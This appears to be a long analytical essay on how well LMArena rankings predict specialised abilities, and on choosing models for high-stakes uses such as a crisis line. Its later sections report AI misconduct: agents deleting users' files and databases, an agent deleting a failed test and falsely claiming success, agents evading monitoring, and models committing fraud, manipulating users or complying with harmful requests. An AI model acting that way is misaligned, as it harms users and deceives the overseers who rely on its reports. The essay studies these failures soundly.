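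Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests two identical versions with a true score of 1,400, and chance makes each recorded score either 10 points too high or 10 points too low. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one version scores 1,410, and in the fourth both score 1,390. The better score is therefore 1,405 on average, 5 points above the true score. With five identical versions, the average best score is about 1,409.

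Real errors vary in size, but the highest score still tends to be too high. After 3,000 votes, the formula above gives a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 27 such scores would be too high by about two standard errors on average, or roughly 13 points. The highest of 50 would be about 14 points too high.

The researchers also tried this on Arena. They submitted the same small Cohere model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The gap is ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, but it was enough to move the model several places. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

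When the versions truly differ, choosing the best one has a second and more lasting effect. Suppose the true Arena scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best would be about 40 points above the average and would win 56% of votes against an average version. Its advantage won't disappear as votes accumulate, because voters really do prefer it. But if the company chose it only for its votes, its other abilities will be better only if they correlate with popularity. If popularity and skill at playing villains are unrelated among the 27 versions, choosing the most popular one raises the company's Arena score by about 40 points but should not improve role-play.

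Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added a separate entry for the version that the public could download. The customised version was one of the models that lost places when LMArena adjusted for style and sentiment in its analysis of tone. A developer who downloaded Llama 4 because of its high place on Arena would have received a different model from the one people had voted for.

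### Training on Arena's data

Testing on Arena also gives a company data, because its models receive visitors' requests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Private tests account for part of the difference, as does how often Arena showed each company's models to visitors. On their busiest days, individual OpenAI and Google models took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka.

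Past requests help companies prepare for the vote because some recur. About 7% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including near-copies.

To estimate how much this data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only the mixture of training examples. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena requests. GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows the copies' results on the MMLU exam.

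| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the share of wins but did not improve the exam results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* infers that the gains are specific to Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues called this an "overfitting risk" when they presented the study at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025.

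The flat MMLU scores don't prove that the improvement was superficial, because a model could become much better at answering people's questions without learning more of the facts that MMLU tests. To find out whether it was, the researchers would have needed to test the three copies on other open-ended tasks, such as emotional support or drafting documents for professionals.

### Arena's reply and its current rules

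Arena rejected several of these findings. It pointed out that its policy on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit as many versions as Arena had room for. Large laboratories test more because they develop more models. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

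Arena also argued that the study greatly overstated the effect of picking the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 private versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen its spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a model with that advantage would get 51.6% of the votes against an otherwise equal opponent. The simple calculation above gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is reasonable.

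This gain also fades, because people who vote after the release don't know which version scored well by luck in testing. If Arena pools the votes, an 11-point gain from 3,000 test votes falls to 5.5 points after another 3,000, and to about 1 point after 27,000 more. Arena argued that any larger improvement must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one.

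Arena correctly objected that the training-data experiment doesn't show that a company could double its wins on Arena, because it used ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions with a model judge and no human votes. The study relies on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but a correlation found among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on similar questions. Similarly, the small model that Tencent trained to do well on SAGE improved much more on SAGE than in everyday chat.

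LMArena presents it as a benefit that companies learn from its users. In an introduction to the site, it wrote that early tests and user data help companies fit their models to what millions of people prefer.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, it began to label a score "preliminary" if the company had tested the model anonymously, and it keeps the label until enough people have voted after the release. It also began to remove votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Since July 2025, it has limited how often the most common requests count, which filters out about 10% of votes, and has given less weight to contests involving models that appear very often.

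Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since 30 April 2026, addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring any company that puts a model on the leaderboard before release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test that version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended after finding that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena had officially retired only 47.

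The policy still lets companies test several versions, withdraw a version before testing is complete, and see the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal and continues to share conversations from private tests with the companies. Scale AI, by contrast, promises not to give outside parties the votes behind its rankings.

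### Which complaints matter for specialised tasks

Inflating a score by picking a lucky result mainly affects fairness between companies. Adding 11 points to the fifth-placed model on 22 November 2026 would have put it third, which is valuable publicity. It would hardly affect a buyer who wants to know whether the model can comfort a grieving customer, because 11 points means only 1.6 extra votes in a hundred, far too few to settle that question. How often Arena shows each company's models also mainly affects fairness, as long as every model gets enough votes for a precise score.

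Retiring models is another fairness problem, and it can also distort comparisons. If Arena stops testing a model while visitors' requests are changing, the model's score still depends largely on the older requests. When a researcher compares old and new models on a specialised test, the results may then disagree with Arena's partly because Arena scored the models on different requests.

The complaints about customised versions and training data matter much more for specialised tasks, because a company that selects and trains its models for Arena's voters can raise its score without making them better at fair allocation or role-play. Giving every company the same data and the same number of private tests would make the contest fairer, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because they could all still be preparing for the same short conversations and the same preference for longer answers.

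Nobody outside the companies knows how much of a current model's score comes from such preparation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested a small model under artificial conditions, and Arena's estimate of 11 points covers only what a company gains by chance from repeated testing. Outsiders could measure the rest only if a company published the Arena scores and specialised test results of all its private versions.

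## Why the results differ from case to case

Correlations between Arena and specialised tests range from −0.62 to 0.77. The table lists the main ones. "Spread" is the number of Arena points between the first and last model in each comparison.

| Test | Judge | Models | Spread | Rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to personal dilemmas | 20 language models | 19 | 185 | 0.30 | −0.19 to 0.67 |
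| Emotional support (SAGE), all models | Simulated user | 18 | 183 | 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.91 |
| SAGE, front-page models | Simulated user | 11 | 88 | 0.68 | 0.12 to 0.91 |
| SAGE, top eight on Arena | Simulated user | 8 | 76 | 0.19 | −0.61 to 0.80 |
| Fair allocation of work | Formula | 20 | 72 | −0.62 | −0.84 to −0.24 |
| Playing villains | Model judges | 18 | 71 | −0.02 | −0.50 to 0.46 |
| Playing moral paragons | Model judges | 18 | 71 | 0.30 | −0.21 to 0.68 |
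| Arena's Expert requests | Arena visitors | 20 | under 60 | 0.63 | 0.25 to 0.84 |
| Replies to personal dilemmas | Paid readers | 9 | unknown | 0.48 | −0.29 to 0.87 |

SAGE's 0.77 isn't comparable with the allocation test's −0.62, because the SAGE models cover two and a half times as many Arena points. When the spreads are similar, at 71 to 76 points, Arena's correlation is 0.19 with emotional support, −0.02 with playing villains and −0.62 with fair allocation. There are too few models to distinguish the first two results from each other, and only the allocation result is clearly different from zero. An explanation therefore has to cover both why Arena predicts so little among leading models and why those with higher Arena scores tend to do worse at fair allocation.

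### Three papers from one group

Researchers at Tencent wrote all three papers that claim a mismatch with Arena, and five people are authors on all three. Each paper introduces a new test, and there would be less need for a new test that ranked models just as Arena does. The results may still be right, but they are not three independent confirmations. Tencent's own model, Hunyuan TurboS, comes last on Arena in both the allocation and villain lists and does better on the group's tests. Without it, the correlations barely change, with rho at −0.59 for allocation and 0.03 for villains.

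Twelve of the 18 models that Yi and colleagues tested on villains also appear in the allocation study by Shi and colleagues, with nearly the same Arena scores. Across the same 12 models, rho with Arena is 0.23 for villains and −0.69 for allocation. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

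The villain and allocation scores are also nearly uncorrelated with each other across the same 12 models (rho = −0.03, interval −0.60 to 0.57). If both tests measured some broad social ability that Arena misses, we'd expect them to rank the models similarly. SAGE shares too few model versions with either list for a useful comparison.

### Range restriction

A standard formula predicts how far a correlation should fall when a comparison covers a narrower group. If r is the correlation in the wide group and u is the standard deviation of Arena scores in the narrow group divided by that in the wide one, then

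expected correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Arena scores have a standard deviation of 56 points across all 18 SAGE models but only 25 among the top eight, a ratio (u) of 0.45. With a correlation of 0.77 across all 18 models, the range-restriction formula gives 0.47 for the top eight. The observed correlation of 0.19 is lower, but 0.47 is well within its interval.

The table has one drop in correlation that range restriction does not explain. Between SAGE's 11 front-page models and its top eight, the spread shrinks only from 88 points to 76. The formula predicts a fall from 0.53 to 0.47, but the correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.19. It had been higher because the 11 included DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini, which were low on both lists, and three models can have that much effect in such a small sample.

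The same formula gives the correlation the role-play and allocation studies should have found if those abilities were tied to Arena scores as closely as SAGE is. Arena scores in both studies have a standard deviation of about 19 points, so u is 0.35 and the expected correlation is 0.39. The result for moral paragons, 0.30, is close to that. The result for villains is −0.02, but its interval still includes 0.39. Yi and colleagues' low correlations may therefore be due only to comparing 18 models with similar Arena scores.

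For allocation, 0.39 is far outside the interval. Narrowing the range of Arena scores shrinks a positive correlation towards zero but does not make it strongly negative. Choosing which models to test can reverse a correlation if the choice depends on both measures, for instance if researchers test only models that score well on one or the other, but Shi and colleagues had no allocation scores to use when choosing models.

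The formula also assumes that the relation is equally strong across the scale. If Arena scores track emotional support well among weak models and poorly among strong ones, the true value for leading models is lower than 0.47. A sample of eight models is too small to tell whether this is the case.

The 2024 study of personal dilemmas found a weaker correlation (rho = 0.30) than SAGE did (0.77). A narrower range of Arena scores does not explain the difference, because the study's 19 models span as many Arena points as SAGE's 18. Much of the gap comes from the three models that wrote the shortest replies.

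### Noise

Noise makes the leading models harder to separate on SAGE. A model's average SAGE score varies by 3 or 4 points by chance, while the top eight models differ by about 7 points on average, which implies a reliability of about 0.77. That would lower the expected correlation from 0.47 to about 0.41. Range restriction, noise and chance variation in a small sample are together enough to explain the correlation among the top eight.

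For villains, noise matters less, because the scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded the instructions. For allocation, it makes the result harder to explain, since noise pulls correlations towards zero and the true relation would then be even more negative than −0.62. A lucky draw is possible but unlikely. If Arena and allocation skill were unrelated, 20 models would give a correlation this far from zero about one time in 280, or about one time in thirty that at least one of nine such comparisons would. (Models from the same company resemble each other, so the real odds are somewhat less extreme.)

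### Different requests and longer conversations

Arena's Expert ranking uses harder requests but keeps the same website and voting task. Among the top 20 models, its rho with the general ranking is 0.63, even though those models are closer together than the ones in the Tencent studies. The general ranking includes the Expert votes, which raises the agreement slightly. Still, the two rankings remain fairly strongly related when only the difficulty of the requests changes.

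The subject can matter more when the task is social. SocialArena's annotators ranked models differently for romance, family and conflict. But in the personal-dilemma study, switching to emotional requests taken from Arena raised the correlation with human readers only from 0.48 to 0.52. So differences in the requests probably explain part of the weak results for role-play, but they don't explain a reversal in the models' order.

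Interaction length alone is a poor explanation for the differences. SAGE conversations run for many turns and produced the highest correlation in the table, while the dilemma study used single replies and produced a low one. Allocation runs for about 100 rounds and villain scenes for several turns, so rho doesn't consistently rise or fall with length. The best evidence that length matters is RP-Bench's correlation of −0.13 between votes on single replies and votes on whole dialogues, but it rests on very few votes.

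### Human voters and model judges

Language models and people sometimes disagree about which models are best. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked models by having a language model judge compare each one with the same fixed opponent. The judge was consistent, as these rankings closely matched its ranking from all possible pairings, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.90. Its preferences differed somewhat from those of Arena's voters. The average tau with Arena's ranking was 0.48, which means that the judge and the voters put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order.

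Other comparisons found much closer agreement. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten assistants, each built by a different AI agent from the same NVIDIA base model. It scored them on 20 benchmarks and ranked them by a blind human vote, modelled on Arena and held at a conference and online. Scores on WildBench and Arena-Hard, which both use a model to judge chat answers, had correlations of 0.95 and 0.85 with the human ranking. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse what they remember about a user, compared eight models' automatically measured failure rates with the preferences of six annotators. The models people preferred tended to fail less often, with correlations of about −0.9 for each of two kinds of failure.

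A model judge can therefore reproduce people's ranking when both look at the same kind of answer. This fits the table, where SAGE uses a simulated user and still agrees with Arena across its full range. Differences between judges could explain some of the gap on villains, since Yi and colleagues report no check by human readers. But they can't explain the allocation result, because a formula computes that score from task counts, rewards and costs.

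### What training changes

Safety training, the villain paper's explanation, may account for why every model plays villains worse than heroes. But we would already expect a weak relation with Arena scores because of range restriction, so safety training isn't needed to explain why Arena rankings don't predict how well the models play villains.

Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that training can raise a model's human ratings without improving its other abilities as much. After the first vote, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models then moved closer to NVIDIA's finished assistant in the style-adjusted human ratings, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. On the benchmarks, the median model closed only another 2% of the distance between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant. Benchmark progress and human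 ratings had a correlation of 0.73 before this extra training, but the changes in the two during it had a correlation of −0.19 (interval −0.74 to 0.52).

Models with higher preference ratings may also have higher benchmark scores, but raising one doesn't reliably raise the other. The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek's agent grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's rating deficit shrank from 207 points to 35. The model trained by MiniMax's agent gained 68 points in voters' ratings, but it also became much more likely to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of such help rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

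Training models to suit voters' tastes could weaken any of the correlations in the table, because all the leading companies do it. But it could produce the negative correlation for allocation only if it made models worse at allocating work, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Faults in the specialised tests

Most faults in a test add noise and pull its correlation with Arena towards zero. A fault can make the correlation negative only if it penalises a trait that is more common in models that rank high on Arena. In the allocation test, that trait may be trust in the members' exam results, which the scoring penalises, or long reasoning, which was common among both the lowest scorers and Arena's leaders.

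*RSI Arena* documents a case in which the same training helped a model in mathematics and hurt it with human voters. Meta's agent trained its model on long chains of reasoning. The model scored 66.7 on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, three times the score of NVIDIA's assistant with its reasoning turned off, but came eighth of ten with human voters. In 8.6% of its answers, the reasoning used up the permitted length before the model had answered, so the website had to force a reply. Across the ten models, AIME scores had a correlation of 0.10 with the human ranking, and scores on HMMT, another mathematics competition, had a correlation of −0.30. Voters were reacting to short or forced answers rather than penalising mathematical skill.

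Research agents, which search the web and write reports, are another example. *DR-Arena* (2026) reports that two existing benchmarks for these agents correlated negatively with Arena's search ranking, while the paper's own automated test had a correlation of 0.94. Each comparison used the same ranking from the same voters, so the difference came from the tests or from which models each test covered. The 0.94 is not a neutral result, because the developers used agreement with Arena as their measure of success. Even so, these results show that two tests of nominally the same ability can give correlations with opposite signs.

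A faulty or unusual scoring rule is therefore the most plausible explanation for the allocation result, especially since assigning work at random beat 15 of the 20 models. This explanation is incomplete because reliance on exam results accounts for little of the link with Arena, and the effect of long reasoning is uncertain. Rerunning the same mayors with the members' costs shown in their profiles would be a simple way to learn more.

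### The case for one general ability

One good reason to expect Arena to predict performance on most tasks is that language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's mental test scores in 1904, and proposed that a single general ability lies behind it. If one ability also drives most of the models' results, any good general ranking will reflect it, and a specialised test that ranks models differently is probably noisy or badly designed.

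Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, which means that two benchmarks put about 77% of pairs of models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Factor analysis measures the same tendency across many tests at once by finding the single number for each model, called a factor, that accounts for the most variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 common benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports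 that a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac found 65.6%. In people, the first factor usually explains only 40 to 60%.

If the general factor explains 70% of the variation in each of two tests, and the tests have nothing else in common, their expected correlation is √0.7 × √0.7, or 0.70. That is close to Epoch AI's median and not far below SAGE's correlation of 0.77 with Arena.

Human preferences seem to reflect the same factor. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran 60 models on 44 tasks. For the 13 models that also had Arena scores, the plain average of a model's task scores correlated with its Arena score at about 0.86. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from more than 2,000 people, including ratings of conversations of 3 to 15 turns. The ratings correlated strongly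 with results on most of the 160 benchmarks they examined.

The study by Schaeffer and colleagues is much weaker evidence than its scale suggests. It covers only four models, all from Meta's Llama 2 family and differing mainly in size. Any two scores that improve with model size will correlate, and two unrelated rankings of four models will match perfectly one time in 24. Resistance to adversarial and unsafe requests was an exception, as it tended to be lower in models with higher benchmark scores.

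### How much the general factor leaves over

The general factor looks larger when a study mixes old and new models, as Epoch AI itself warns. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any sensible test would rank the later model higher. Another Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used only benchmarks created since 2023, and its first factor accounted for about half of the variation.

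Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed earlier and later models separately. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released after September 2024. Four models are too few to support Krakauer's interpretation that the share fell because training models to reason at length made them more specialised. With so few models, even unrelated scores would often give a figure close to 64%. A narrower range of models would also lower the share.

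*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis of results for over 4,000 open models, also finds more than one ability. Of the six structures it tested, the one that fitted best had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Some systematic error remained under all six, and about 9% of the variation that mattered for rankings was associated with who had submitted the model. As models got larger, progress on one benchmark sometimes came with worse results on another.

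A single score can't represent the strengths and weaknesses that one company's models share. After the general factor, Epoch AI's analysis found a second factor that was positive for tasks where a model operates software and negative for vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so it was named "Claudiness". Epoch AI found this factor only borderline significant, but Claude models are also prominent exceptions elsewhere. They did better on SAGE than expected from their Arena scores, and worse at playing villains.

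Maimon and colleagues examined which abilities Arena's voters reward. They reduced the 44 tasks to eight skills and found that general language understanding and factual knowledge followed Arena closely, while numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning correlated with it only weakly. Social and ethical judgement followed it unevenly, which they attribute to Arena's requests seldom calling for such judgement. With 13 models, these patterns are suggestive at best, and the results depend heavily on the method. The average of the eight skills had a correlation of 0.73 with Arena, but the correlation fell to 0.28 when the researchers summarised the same data with a different standard technique.

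### Whether the shared factor extends to new tasks

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor, and benchmark scores look much the same under either. In what it calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves it gets better results everywhere. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate and improve together only because customers want all of them and companies work on all of them.

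If the general factor is deep, a model with a high Arena score should also be better at specialised tasks such as comforting people or dividing up work, even if nobody trained it for them. If the factor is contingent, the model will be better only at what its developer worked on. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view because of the Claude results, and suggests checking whether scores on an unusual test follow the general factor. The factor studies can't show which view is right, since their benchmarks mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, code and reading.

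SAGE, the villain test and the allocation test come close to the kind of check Epoch AI has in mind, and their results are mixed. Emotional-support scores rose with general preference across a wide range of models, which favours the deep view. Yet Tencent raised a small model's SAGE score from 13 to 79 with almost no change in its mathematics or programming, which could happen if the abilities are separate. The role-play results fit either view. The allocation results fit neither unless the scoring is at fault, because their correlation with general preference is strongly negative, and separate abilities should give one near zero.

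Even if the general-ability argument is right, Arena is of little help in choosing among leading models. Suppose its true correlation with a specialised test is 0.73 across a wide range of models, which is the median correlation Epoch AI found between benchmarks. Among models as close together as those in the allocation and villain studies, the range-restriction formula reduces that correlation to about 0.35. Arena would then identify the better of two models about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

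## Choosing a model for high-stakes use

For most purposes, a buyer loses little by picking the second-best model on a shortlist. The choice matters more when a model talks to people in danger or controls a company's files and accounts, because one severe failure can outweigh thousands of pleasant replies. Arena voters would also never see many of these failures.

### Conduct that a vote can miss

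An agent can give a good answer and then do damage. In July 2026 the developer Joey Kudish reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had completed a task correctly and then started an unrequested cleanup. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a subagent (a second model that the first one delegates work to) received a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting files from Kudish's home directory. Kudish had backups. Other developers reported losing files and whole databases, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Nobody has confirmed a single cause, and there are too few complaints to estimate how often this happens.

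*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced, with a green tick, that it had converted the set. Someone voting on that closing message alone would have had no reason to mark it down.

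A model may also give honest advice but act dishonestly. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) turned US court cases into 159 business scenarios, such as whether to describe product tests as "independent" when the company paid for them. Nobody told the models to deceive. Across 20 models, 3.0% of responses were fraudulent when the model advised a user, 14.7% when it drafted a message for the user to send, and 21.4% when it acted on the user's behalf. Most Arena conversations are closer to advice than to action, so voters would see these models at their most honest. Rates for individual models ranged from almost 0 to over 40%, so the choice of model matters. An instruction to obey the law lowered the rates, and instructions to maximise profit raised them.

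### CogManip: manipulation and Arena scores

Manipulation is a harder problem for a leaderboard, because people may prefer the reply that manipulates them. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for manipulation and compared the results for 12 of them with their Arena scores of 12 May 2026. The test used 1,000 scenarios in which someone wants help with a purchase, a life decision, a political issue, a rule with unclear limits, or their feelings. OpenAI's GPT-4o played that person for four turns. It also judged the tested model's replies and private reasoning, giving 0 to 10 points for each of 15 tactics, including false urgency, invented authority, flattery and encouraging dependence, for a maximum total of 150.

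Four of the 13 models compared, the high-risk group, averaged more than 30 points, and the other nine scored significantly lower. The four were Gemini 3.1 Pro (Arena score 1,492), Kimi K2.6 (1,462), Qwen3.6-Plus (1,448) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (1,424). The only other model with an Arena score above 1,420 was GPT-5.4, with 1,468.

Whatever the order within the two groups, the correlation (rho) between Arena score and manipulation lies between 0.13 and 0.96, so the models people preferred tended to manipulate more. If the two were unrelated, the four high-risk models would rank this high in the Arena only about one time in seventy. Yue and colleagues suggest that greater general ability may increase the potential for manipulation, but that this link can be avoided, as in GPT-5.4.

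This result is less alarming because the test gives each model a hidden goal, which it must never mention, and a description of the user's weaknesses. A high score therefore partly reflects how well a model carries out a manipulative assignment, and models that follow instructions well are likely to do well on Arena too. Yue and colleagues describe some of DeepSeek-V3.2's manipulation as spontaneous, but even their standard condition included a hidden goal. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of deception and similar conduct need stronger evidence before anyone bases a deployment decision on them. They write that unclear concepts and weak experimental designs lead researchers to read too much into what a model does.

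The judging adds more uncertainty. The judge has instructions to look for as many tactics as possible and to be reluctant to give a zero. On 1,680 conversations that people also scored, the correlation between the judge and the human annotators was 0.46, so they shared only about a fifth of the variation. Long replies may also have given the judge more to find. The four high-risk models wrote about 1.7 times as much per turn as the low-risk models other than GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 wrote more than any other model and was still low-risk, so length can't be the whole explanation.

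CogManip's most useful finding for a buyer is that instructions can change how manipulative a model is. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered its score for encouraging dependence by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. Adding goals, such as keeping the conversation going, raised the two scores by 0.70 and 0.36. Neither change made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. A company that tells its support model to keep people engaged could make it more manipulative in a way that no public ranking would have predicted.

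### Arena's measures of conduct

Arena now measures some of what votes don't capture. Its Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models using 90,000 real sessions in which they worked as agents. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the index covers three kinds of failure: taking actions the user didn't ask for, attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished work that isn't finished, which Arena calls deceptive completion.

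Arena lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and reports that newer generations do better. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

The order differs from Arena's text ranking. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the index in October, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. In the text ranking of 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth and OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen. The two lists cover different work, so comparing them doesn't show whether likeable models behave worse. But a buyer who shortlisted models from the top of the text ranking would have missed some of those that did best on conduct.

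An agent's behaviour also depends on the software around it and on any subagents it uses. Kudish lost files because a subagent acted on a bad path, so it is hard to say how much the main model contributed to the loss. Arena faced the same difficulty in the agent ranking it introduced in June 2026. It tries to separate the main model's contribution from those of subagents, image generators and the surrounding software by estimating the "net improvement" in performance from choosing one component.

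The number of sessions in the index limits how finely it can rank models that rarely fail. If the sessions are spread evenly, each model has about 3,300. A model that fails in 2% of sessions would have about 67 failures, and one that fails in 0.2% would have about 7, so that difference is easy to detect. But a count of 7 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.08% to 0.43%, so two models with similarly low failure rates could swap ranks by chance.

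On 3 December Arena added a safety ranking for agents, which so far covers 15 models with downloadable weights. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. From 180,000 real conversations, Arena took 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. Each model was given each request five times on an isolated computer system with no internet connection, and other models judged whether it had helped.

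On average, the models complied with the request in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. In 29.5% of cases, the model took an action with one of its tools before eventually refusing. A voter who read only the refusal would probably have approved of it. Arena describes the ranking as a preview and has not yet tested GPT, Claude or Gemini models this way, so a buyer can't use it to compare those models with the 15 it covers.

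### Preference and harm over 10,000 conversations

Suppose that model A would win 60% of votes against model B. That is a lead of about 70 Arena points, roughly twice the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. Suppose also that A fails severely in 2% of conversations, and B in 0.2%. Over 10,000 conversations:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which people would prefer its reply | 6,000 | 4,000 |
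| Severe failures | 200 | 20 |

Choosing A gives people the reply they like better in 2,000 more conversations but causes 180 more severe failures, or one for about every 11 of those conversations. A is therefore the better choice only if a severe failure is less than about 11 times as bad as getting the less popular reply. That might be true for a program that recommends films, but it can't be true for one that talks to suicidal people, where a severe failure could contribute to a death and the less popular reply may only be a little stiff.

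The difference is also large for frequent users. If failures are independent, someone who has 20 conversations with A has a 33% chance of at least one severe failure, compared with 4% for B.

Arena votes would hardly reflect this. Even if voters caught every severe failure, A's score would fall by only about 6 points more than B's, so a buyer needs a separate figure for the failure rate.

Princeton's *Safety on GAIA*, a ranking of agents on a test of general assistance, reports safety separately from accuracy and reliability. Its top eight agents all have an overall safety score of 1.00, although their accuracy ranges from 20% to 75%. But five of them score only 0.75 or 0.50 on the harm component, so even a separate safety score can hide a low score on one component if it is an average.

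### The rule of three

Rare failures take a lot of testing to find. If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. At a 1% failure rate, the model would fail about 100 times in 10,000 conversations. To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

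Completing 300 trials without a failure is still useful evidence, because Model A, which fails 2% of the time, would almost certainly fail at least once and would pass only about once in 430 attempts. Model B would pass 55% of the time, so a buyer who insists on a perfect record would reject it nearly half the time. If a model fails once in 300 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 1.6%.

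The rule assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. In Arena's safety test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash helped with a harmful request in 44.2% of runs. If every run had been independent, it would have helped at least once in five runs with about 95% of the requests. 凤凰网 reports that the actual figure was 68.3%, because the model helped repeatedly with some requests and consistently refused others. So 60 scenarios with five runs each provide less evidence than 300 different scenarios. In the worst case, where every run of a scenario ends the same way, they count as only 60 trials, and the upper limit is 5%.

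The rule also assumes that the judges notice every failure. If they notice only half, a clean record in 300 trials is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 2%. The trials must also resemble real use, which is harder to arrange if a model can detect a test. Arena gave this as a reason for its Alignment Index, arguing that fixed benchmarks stop working once models recognise them.

### Choosing a model for a crisis line

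Imagine a charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. At busy times the wait is 20 minutes, and some people stop waiting. The charity wants a model to chat with people until a volunteer is free.

The charity first writes down the task and the severe failures, before anyone has become attached to a particular model. The model should listen, ask whether the person is safe, and pass on what it learns. It fails severely if it overlooks a clear sign that someone may kill themselves, gives information that would help them do it, discourages them from contacting other people, or says it has alerted a volunteer when it hasn't. The last is the deceptive completion that Arena found among coding and office agents, and here it could leave someone waiting for help that isn't coming. The charity also decides in advance that it can accept an upper limit of 1% on the rate of severe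 failures while a volunteer watches every conversation and can step in, and 0.1% before the model works unwatched.

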